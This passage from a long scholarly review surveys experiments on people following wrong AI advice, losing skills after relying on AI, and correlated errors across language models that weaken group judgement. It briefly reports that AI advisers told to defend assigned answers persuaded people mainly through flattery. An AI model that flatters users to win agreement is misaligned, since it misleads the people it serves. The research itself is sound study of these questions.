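Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so they can't tell which helped. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback can help without payment, because their participants got no money for right answers but still learned to distrust a model that was always wrong.

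Trust in AI was the best predictor of who would follow wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and accepted more of its errors. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rejected more of its errors. Those high in "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard, used the assistant less and did better when it was wrong. In Study 2, only trust clearly predicted whether people followed the assistant's advice, and frequent users scored no lower on the intelligence test than people who hardly used it. All three traits mattered when Shaw and Nave pooled the data. Jones and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition resisted persuasion best.

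### Following wrong advice and surrendering to it

Shaw and Nave measured surrender on puzzles where a person consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer. They counted a case as surrender if the person gave that answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. Surrender made up 73.2 percent of cases and offloading 19.7 percent. In the remaining 7.1 percent, people rejected the assistant's answer but gave another wrong one. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9 percent.

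This coding uses a person's answer to infer how they thought. Someone might work through the assistant's explanation step by step and still miss the mistake, which would be poor deliberation rather than none. Someone else might reject the advice without any reasoning because she remembers the puzzle from school.

The planted errors were also the answers people are most tempted to give anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in Study 1 by 14.3 points, but people asked for advice on only 52.8 percent of the puzzles where the assistant was wrong. If accuracy on the other puzzles was unaffected, then about 27 times per 100 consultations, the wrong advice made people miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. They followed it about 80 times per 100, which would count as surrender, but in roughly two-thirds of those cases they would probably have been wrong without the assistant. They may still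 have accepted the answer without thinking, but the assistant did not replace any sound reasoning. Shaw and Nave could separate these cases from the rest by asking for a first hunch before letting people open the assistant, as in the experiments De Neys describes.

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. Their results support this. In Study 1, an assistant that was right half the time raised average accuracy from about 46 to about 51 percent. If people had used the assistant the same way regardless of its record, any assistant that was right more than 36 percent of the time would have raised their average accuracy. People who use chatbots every day have good reason to expect a much better record than that on short puzzles, and nobody had told the participants that this one would be wrong so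 often. The experiments therefore partly show what happens when people have sensible expectations of an assistant and someone secretly makes it less accurate.

This defence works less well once people know about the errors. In Study 3, participants who received feedback learned within minutes that some answers they had taken from the assistant were wrong, but frequent users still solved only 40.6 percent of the puzzles on which it misled them. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from a robot. The advice was random. Although the researchers had warned participants that the robot had limited abilities and might be wrong, about two-thirds changed their minds when it disagreed with them.

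There is also evidence that users evaluate the advice they get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compares AI systems that always give advice with systems that sometimes hold back. Among people who considered themselves experts, acceptance declined over time when the AI always gave advice, probably because evaluating the advice took more and more effort, not because it contained mistakes. Someone who accepted every answer without thinking would not make that effort. The researchers measured effort only after the tasks, so they treat this explanation as consistent with their data but not proven.

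Ordinary dual-process theory can explain all of these results without a third system. System 1 may use a simple rule, such as "the assistant is usually right", and System 2 may seldom find a reason to override it. Shaw and Nave expected feedback to help decide between the two explanations, since a rule based on the assistant's apparent accuracy should weaken when people learn of its errors. With feedback, people followed the assistant less often but did not stop. That could mean that surrender involves more than a rule of thumb, or that people need more than seven puzzles to unlearn the rule.

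### "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong but did not let them decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because text on the internet rarely mentions them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of these questions wrong.

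In their first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined only 6 percent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In a later experiment, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 percent. The effect was similar when the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, as AI summaries now do above many search results. The share of questions they declined then fell from 35 to 1 percent.

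Financial incentives helped a little. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, those with access to the model declined 8 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, asked for advice less often and got more answers right. But people with the same incentives and no AI declined 41 percent of the time.

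Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to several leading models, all of them failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to such models had some reason to expect a useful answer, and a confidence of 76 percent would be about right for a source that is correct three times out of four. The experiments are better evidence of how completely an available answer can replace doubt than of whether it is foolish to rely on that answer.

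They match the case in De Neys's formula where a person has no hunch. They matter to groups because "I don't know" is useful information for other people. If an engineer at the footbridge firm admits she doesn't know how fast the river erodes its bed, her colleagues can look for someone who does. If she passes on a model's figure instead, they may not find out that nobody in the firm understands the question.

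### What the critics mean for Hila's argument

Hila uses dual-process theory as background for his account of collective justification. The theory's critics dispute how cleanly one can separate deliberate effort from the rest of thinking.

De Neys's evidence against exclusivity weakens any simple link between slow thinking and good answers. If people who solve a puzzle usually do so at once, a group doesn't lose its correct answers merely because its members stop deliberating. Deliberation can also make matters worse, since people sometimes use it to find arguments for a mistaken hunch. But another result De Neys reports supports Hila. People who got a logic problem right at first often struggled to say why, and justified their answer much better once they had thought about it. Deliberation may therefore do less to make people right than to give them reasons they can offer others, which Hila's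 internalist condition requires.

On De Neys's account, good intuitions come from practice. If so, Hila is more likely to feel that a model's figure is wrong if she has done many load calculations, and that feeling would make her check it. People who never practised would have no competing intuition to make them doubt the figure. De Neys acknowledges that there is still little direct evidence that people acquire these intuitions through practice. Whether routine use of AI erodes skills that people already have is a separate question.

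Other psychologists would give up the two systems altogether. In another commentary on De Neys, Sherman and Klein argue that the two systems are a useful way to think about behaviour but rarely describe it accurately. For example, an experienced driver steers with little effort, which is typical of System 1, but also intentionally, which is typical of System 2. They note that detecting a conflict seems to take attention and effort, although De Neys assigns it to System 1. If he replies that System 1 must have an effortless version of any process that seems to need System 2, they do not see how anyone could disprove this. Shiffrin, Schneider and Logan defend the distinction on the grounds that psychologists have found some form of it useful for more than a century.

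Hila could accept Sherman and Klein's view without changing much. His argument depends on people examining reasons less often when good answers are easy to get, however many systems they use to do it. But he would then have to support this claim with studies of what people do, because dual-process theory would no longer give him independent grounds for expecting it.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber make a different objection. They argue that reasoning is itself a kind of intuition, one about reasons (summarised in Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, 2026). In their view, it evolved for devising and evaluating arguments meant to persuade other people, not for helping a solitary thinker find the truth. This fits Ambardekar's point that people correct their beliefs better when others challenge them.

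If Mercier and Sperber are right, telling each person to reflect more would do little for collective justification. Hila's normative condition would work better as a rule about discussion, for instance that an engineer must defend her figure to a colleague who has reason to doubt it. Mercier and Sperber's theory also gives Hila a new reason to worry about AI, because someone who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague may lose the disagreement that would have made her think. On the same theory, people can judge a chatbot's arguments as critically as anyone else's, which is a reason for hope. Those in Shaw and Nave's study seldom did so, but the wrong answers they saw usually matched a common hunch, so many participants saw nothing to dispute.

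Chuma and colleagues go further and compare a language model to a sophist, who produces conviction without knowledge. The comparison fits a model told to defend whatever answer the experimenter assigns, like the ones Jones and colleagues used, but not a model whose proof a checker can reject. Even without a checker, a model could help by raising objections to its user's view, though Jones and colleagues give some reason for caution. In one of their experiments, participants relied on AI advisers 83 percent of the time and on human advisers 65 percent. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and it prepares users poorly for an argument.

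A rough calculation shows how individual errors could affect a group that argues well. Suppose three people try one of Shaw and Nave's puzzles separately and then discuss it, and that anyone who has solved it can convince the other two. If each has a 45.8 percent chance of solving it, the rate for people working alone in Study 1, and their successes are independent, at least one of them will solve it about 84 percent of the time. If each can first consult an assistant, the figure falls to about 68 percent when the assistant is wrong and rises to about 98 percent when it is right. When the assistant is wrong, a person who has solved the puzzle may also find it harder to convince the other two, because they arrive with an explanation for the wrong answer and more confidence in it than they would otherwise have had.

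## Whether reliance reduces understanding and skill

Accepting a wrong answer does a group little lasting harm if the person who accepted it can still work out the right one later. Hila's argument depends on a longer-lasting effect, in which people who rely on language models later understand less, or can do less, without them. A surveyor who has calculated areas by hand for twenty years might lose the skill, or a trainee who starts out with a model might never acquire it. Most experiments involve people like the trainee, because researchers can run such experiments in an afternoon. They let some people use AI while learning or practising, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it.

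### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already contained each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Each session took about 15 minutes. Pay did not depend on getting answers right, and people could skip any problem, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

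| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test beforehand, which fixed this, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment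 could easily have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of participants with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group solved 65 percent of the last three problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as participants who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

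People without AI had also just practised on 11 problems alone, so some of the gap may come from practice that the AI group missed. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers may make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do. Someone on a flat fee might also see little point in doing fractions by hand after watching a machine do them, though this would matter less for an engineer who has to sign off a bridge. Everyone took the final problems straight after the earlier ones, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the effect lasts until the next day.

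### Chatbots that answer and chatbots that teach

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, tested two versions of GPT-4 in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned each class to practise with a plain chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld the full solution, or only books and notes.

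Pupils with books and notes averaged 28 percent on the practice problems. The plain chatbot raised this to about 42 percent and the tutor to about 64 percent. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored about 27 percent and those with books about 32 percent, a relative difference of 17 percent. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as those with books. Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less.

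The plain chatbot was right only about half the time when the researchers asked it for answers, but its mistakes do not seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores. Bastani and colleagues attribute most of the loss to pupils using the chatbot as a crutch, which a more accurate model would not prevent. The tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores but neither helped nor harmed their exam performance. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports a similar result from a course on mathematical proof, where a tutoring chatbot improved students' homework but not their performance in independent exams.

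*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can instead help people learn. In the experiment, 211 students at an American college had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use an ordinary ChatGPT account, and about two-thirds of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI averaged about 63 percent, compared with 56 percent for the others. A week later the averages were about 54 and 50 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. The students who had been allowed to use AI also wrote somewhat better essays without it that week, but this difference could be due to chance too.

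Some of the immediate gain may be due to cheating, since students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later. The experiment also kept study time nearly equal, whereas a student at home can let ChatGPT write the essay and spend less time studying. *The GPT Surprise* (2024), which reports a trial with 5,831 students on a free online programming course, suggests that this matters. Offering GPT-4 reduced engagement with the course, although students who took up the offer did better in the exam. Only 14 percent of those offered GPT-4 had used it by the exam.

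In another trial, by contrast, undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on a test weeks later (Barcaui, 2025, as described in Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Thinking Less, Trusting More*).

How people use the AI may explain much of this disagreement. Most of the ChatGPT users in the American college experiment asked it to explain things, and only 9 percent, or about six people, used it purely to do the work for them. They handed in much better essays than students without AI, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, though six people are too few to prove anything. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards better ways of using the same tool, for example by requiring them to take notes, and this raised later test scores in four of them. They also report that among Chinese secondary pupils,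 the exam losses from AI occurred mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI did just as well in exams as their classmates if they spent as long on their homework.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to about the 58th percentile. Many of these experiments used AI adapted for teaching. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to get mathematics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. People with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with none, and about as much as those with the tutors' hints. The pooled result therefore refutes the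 claim that learning with AI generally makes people worse at working alone, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that will do the whole assignment if asked.

### Learning a skill at work

Working adults have less reason than students to learn what they can get from a machine. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, and the others averaged 67 percent. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

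Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had worked. The four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent. Two others also had it write their code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 percent. Four who kept asking it to find or fix their errors averaged 24 percent. These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, but the pattern resembles the one among the college students.

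The biggest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. They had not planned to compare types of question, so this result needs confirmation. They also gave the quiz on the same day as the task, so like Liu and colleagues, they can't say how long the difference lasts.

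AI can also improve skills at work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) of an AI assistant that helps patent lawyers draft documents. Senior lawyers who had used it did better work afterwards without it, but junior lawyers did not, perhaps because only the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. If so, a firm's senior lawyers might improve while the junior lawyers who should eventually replace them learn no more than before.

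### Doctors who already had the skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors lost an established skill after they began using AI. The system marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera; it is not a language model. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

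Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterward, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It would be striking if a few months of using AI had made such experienced doctors noticeably worse.

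The study was observational, though, and the patients in the second period differed from those in the first. They were slightly younger, for example, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also points out that the study does not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for polyps. Doctors who hurried would have found fewer polyps even if their skill had not changed.

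A later Norwegian study did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of patients in the three periods. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse in the last period than in the first.

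In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth after AI was introduced were 0.69 times what they had been before. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, they were 0.93 times as high (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12). The Norwegians' skill may have declined a little, but probably less than the Polish doctors' skill appeared to. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths. The AI also did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it.

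### Surveys and brain recordings

Surveys can cover months of ordinary use, which short experiments can't. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. This finding is about effort during the task, and making less effort does not necessarily mean losing the skill.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, how routinely they used it, and how they approached their coursework. Students who used AI more reported less reflection, less need to understand why things work, and less critical thinking. The link was strongest for reflection, where students whose use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower. Earlier experience with AI did not seem to protect them.

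Suppose Ana uses a chatbot for every assignment and says she rarely reflects on her work, while Ben hardly uses one and reflects a lot. The survey results would be the same whether the chatbot made Ana less reflective, she was already like that at school and took to chatbots because they suited her, or a night job leaves her no time to reflect or to do assignments herself.

Statistical modelling does not solve this problem. Choudhuri and colleagues assumed that use affects reflection and estimated the strength of that effect. If both are measured on a standard scale and no other variables are included, assuming that reflection affects use gives exactly the same number. They acknowledge that their survey, which asked each student once, shows association, not causation. Asking students before they began using AI and again a year later would help, though the night job might still distort the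 result. Randomly assigning AI, as Barcaui did, rules out both alternative explanations.

A much-discussed study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed less activity in networks associated with creativity and cognitive control, remembered less of what they had written, and felt less ownership of it. Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. The brain recordings are also hard to interpret, since people who have a machine write part of an essay do less of the work, and one would expect less brain activity. The most direct evidence on a lasting effect comes from a final session in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Only 18 people took part, and half of them were instead switching from writing without ChatGPT to writing with it.

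### Which skills a group needs to keep

Someone who regards language models as one more reliable source can argue that much of the skill loss these studies measure is harmless, provided the machine does the job well and somebody can still tell when it goes wrong. Few engineers can still work out a square root by hand, for example, and bridges are no less safe as a result. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code writing out of their quiz because a programmer can easily correct faulty syntax with an AI query or a web search, but they tested debugging because people need it to supervise what AI writes.

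Liu and colleagues object that a skill may be useful mainly because it helps people learn another. Few people need to multiply fractions by hand at work, but a pupil who can't will struggle with algebra. Checking may likewise depend on practice, as De Neys's account of intuition suggests.

Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people can learn how to check without giving up AI. Seven of their programmers asked the assistant only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They scored 65 percent, almost the same as the average for programmers without AI. A group may lose the most by handing over the work of dealing with errors.

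The skill that matters for collective justification is judging a model's answer without relying on the model, and revising the answer when circumstances change. At the footbridge firm, this means noticing that delivery vans have made one of the ten assumptions false. Coverage requires only that, for each assumption, at least one person at the firm can do this.

But a modest fall in individual skill can greatly increase the number of errors that a group misses. Suppose three programmers each have an independent 67 percent chance of spotting a given bug, the average quiz score of those without AI. All three will miss it about 3.6 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the average score with AI, they will all miss it 12.5 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because the quiz did not measure how likely people are to spot a bug in real work.

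Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest to measuring the skill of checking a language model's work. The colonoscopy studies measure something similar, since a doctor who finds fewer polyps unaided is less likely to notice one that the system has missed. None of these studies measures coverage, because they test people individually and report averages or totals. Researchers could measure it by planting errors in AI-written work at firms that adopt AI at different times, and counting the errors that at least two employees catch. They would have to repeat the test for years, because many of the people who now catch errors were trained before language models were available.

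## What happens when many people consult the same models

A group can become less reliable even as each of its members becomes more reliable, when people who used to make different mistakes start making the same ones.

### Why a majority can know better than its members

Suppose a county's birdwatchers have a panel of eleven members who vote on whether a photograph shows a rare warbler or a common one that looks much like it. Each member is right 70 percent of the time, and one member's mistake makes no other member's mistake more likely. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

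C(11, *k*) × 0.7<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.3<sup>11−*k*</sup>

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from eleven. Adding this up for every *k* from 6 to 11 gives about 0.92, so the majority is right 92 percent of the time. The panel's verdict therefore deserves more confidence than any member's own opinion.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, and that chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, larger groups do worse. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of the original theorem. Everyone votes for one of two options, the majority decides, and the voters are equally accurate and better than chance. The voters are also independent of one another, which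 may not hold if they consult the same language model. Later theorems relax some of these assumptions.

### When the panel asks a model

Suppose that all eleven members send the photograph to the same model, which is right 90 percent of the time, and adopt its answer. Each member's accuracy rises from 70 to 90 percent, but the panel's accuracy falls from 92 to 90 percent because the panel is now wrong whenever the model is. The table shows what happens if only some members follow the model and the others judge independently.

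| Members who follow the model | Average accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 92% |
| 2 | 74% | 95% |
| 4 | 77% | 93% |
| 5 | 79% | 91% |
| 6 | 81% | 90% |
| 11 | 90% | 90% |

The panel does best when two members follow the model. Once six do, they form a majority, and the other five can no longer outvote them when the model is wrong. But switching to the model always makes an individual member more likely to be right, so the panel has the same conflict between private and shared benefit as the knowledge-collapse model. The panel would do even better, reaching 96 percent accuracy, if all eleven members judged the photograph themselves and then counted the model's answer as two extra votes.

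But if the panel follows a more accurate model, one that is right 97 percent of the time, it makes fewer than half as many mistakes as it did by voting independently.

The comparison also reverses if the members were never independent. Suppose they all learned from the same field guide, and in one case in five they all follow its advice, which is right 70 percent of the time. Each member is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but the panel is right only about 88 percent of the time, so the 90 percent model is an improvement. However many members the panel had, it would still follow wrong advice from the guide in 6 percent of cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes the same kind of limit for committees of language models. Real groups share textbooks, teachers and newspapers, so comparing a model with an ideally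 independent crowd makes the model look worse than it should.

### When agreement is weak evidence

If all eleven members independently identify the bird as the rare warbler, and the two species were equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 11,000 to 1 that they are right. If all eleven copied the model, the odds are only 9 to 1. Someone who knew that each member was right 90 percent of the time, but not that they shared a source, would put the odds at about 31 billion to 1.

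People can easily make the same mistake outside a panel. A reader might find the warbler reported on a club's website, in a local newspaper and in three forum posts, and count five sources, although all five writers asked the same model. If another model then searches the web and cites those pages, the claim will seem even better supported. Similarly, anyone reading the hospital committee's guidelines would have seen a unanimous vote without knowing that all seven members had asked one model about the drug combination.

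Disagreement can be a sign that advisers are independent. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), Sasahara, Naito and Fujie calculated that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will disagree with the rest about 61 percent of the time. Eleven independent birdwatchers who each identify 70 percent of photographs correctly would be unanimous on only about 2 percent of them. A panel that agrees much more often either has easy photographs or shares a source. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related pieces of evidence as independent.

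### Whether different models make different mistakes

The panel could try to keep its independence by using models from several companies. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. In the second set, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

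Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. To estimate how much independent information a group of *n* models provides, they used the formula

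*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. With three models and a correlation of 0.56, this gives about 1.4 independent judges. The models were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their majority was right 93 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

Independence alone does not make a group accurate. Hossain and colleagues also tested a group of eleven models, including five much weaker ones. It provided as much independent information as 3.8 judges, but its majority was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models.

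*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that groups of three copies of the same model were no more accurate after deliberating than the average of their separate estimates.

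Even when the correlation between pairs of models is low, all of them can fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2 percent represents only 17 problems and could include some with mistakes in the answer key.

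Researchers can use forecasts about world events to test whether models' errors spread to people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of any such correlation comes from the events, since two sensible forecasters will both be far off when something unlikely happens.

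Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had influenced people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasts moved towards the models' predictions after ChatGPT's release, but this could be because both moved towards the truth. The test would probably have missed a small effect. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after January 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

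### Whether models make writing and research more alike

Many questions have no single right answer, and a group benefits from hearing several answers to them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with unrelated answers scoring between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from the same model were even more alike, with an average above 0.8 for 79 percent of the requests.

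These scores exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to the same request will have something in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. They increased the variety of the models' answers just by changing the instructions, but when they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80 percent of the answers still compared time to a river.

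Studies that include people generally find less variety with AI. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than ideas from people in all five datasets it compared. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes research in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

People who work with AI also produce less varied ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that variety was 0.86 standard deviations lower with AI assistance. This is a large effect, but it comes from a small number of studies. The effect may depend on how people use the model. In a trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy users' essays resembled one another, while essays by people who used the model only for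 advice or search were more like those written without it.

Similar wording does not necessarily make a group's beliefs less justified, since many people can describe the same fact in nearly the same words. The variety of factual claims is more relevant. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reports that this variety has generally increased in models' outputs over time. The study covered 155 topics, some specific to one of 12 countries.

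Variety matters most when nobody knows the answer yet. If ten laboratories ask the same model why fish are dying in a lake and all get "low oxygen", they may all measure oxygen and never test for a toxin. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyzed 41.3 million research papers for signs of such narrowing. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. However, AI use was associated with a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

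This result is limited evidence about chatbots in particular. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025, so many of them used older kinds of AI. The scientists who adopted AI may also have differed from the rest in other ways. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to be more novel. However, individual papers can become more novel while the field as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

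AI can also widen research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins that already had one. The study of 41.3 million papers found AI research moving towards subjects with plenty of data, whereas AlphaFold supplied data on subjects that had little. The effect of an AI tool on the range of research may therefore depend on whether it uses existing data or supplies data that was missing.

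### A model that learns from beliefs it has shaped

People repeat models' output in their own writing, and developers train later models on that writing. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop mathematically. In the model, everyone starts with an independent and equally good estimate of some number, then repeatedly revises it by averaging the estimates of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's current estimates, and people give its output some weight in their next revision.

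Suppose the 200 residents of a town and the 100 residents of a nearby village estimate how much water their shared aquifer holds. The best answer is the plain average of the first estimates, which gives the town two-thirds of the weight. But people listen mostly to their neighbours. If two people from the same place are ten times as likely to talk as two people from different places, everyone eventually agrees on a figure that gives the town 78 percent of the weight.

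The AI's output *a* and person *i*'s belief *p*<sub>i</sub> change from one period to the next according to

*a*<sub>t+1</sub> = ρ *a*<sub>t</sub> + (1 − ρ) *m*<sub>t</sub>

*p*<sub>i,t+1</sub> = (1 − β<sub>i</sub>) *n*<sub>i,t</sub> + β<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub>

Here *m* is the weighted average of the beliefs the AI trains on, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the average belief of the people *i* listens to, and β<sub>i</sub> is how much *i* relies on the AI. The share of its old output that the AI keeps is ρ, so the AI updates slowly when ρ is high. The AI starts with an average of people's first estimates.

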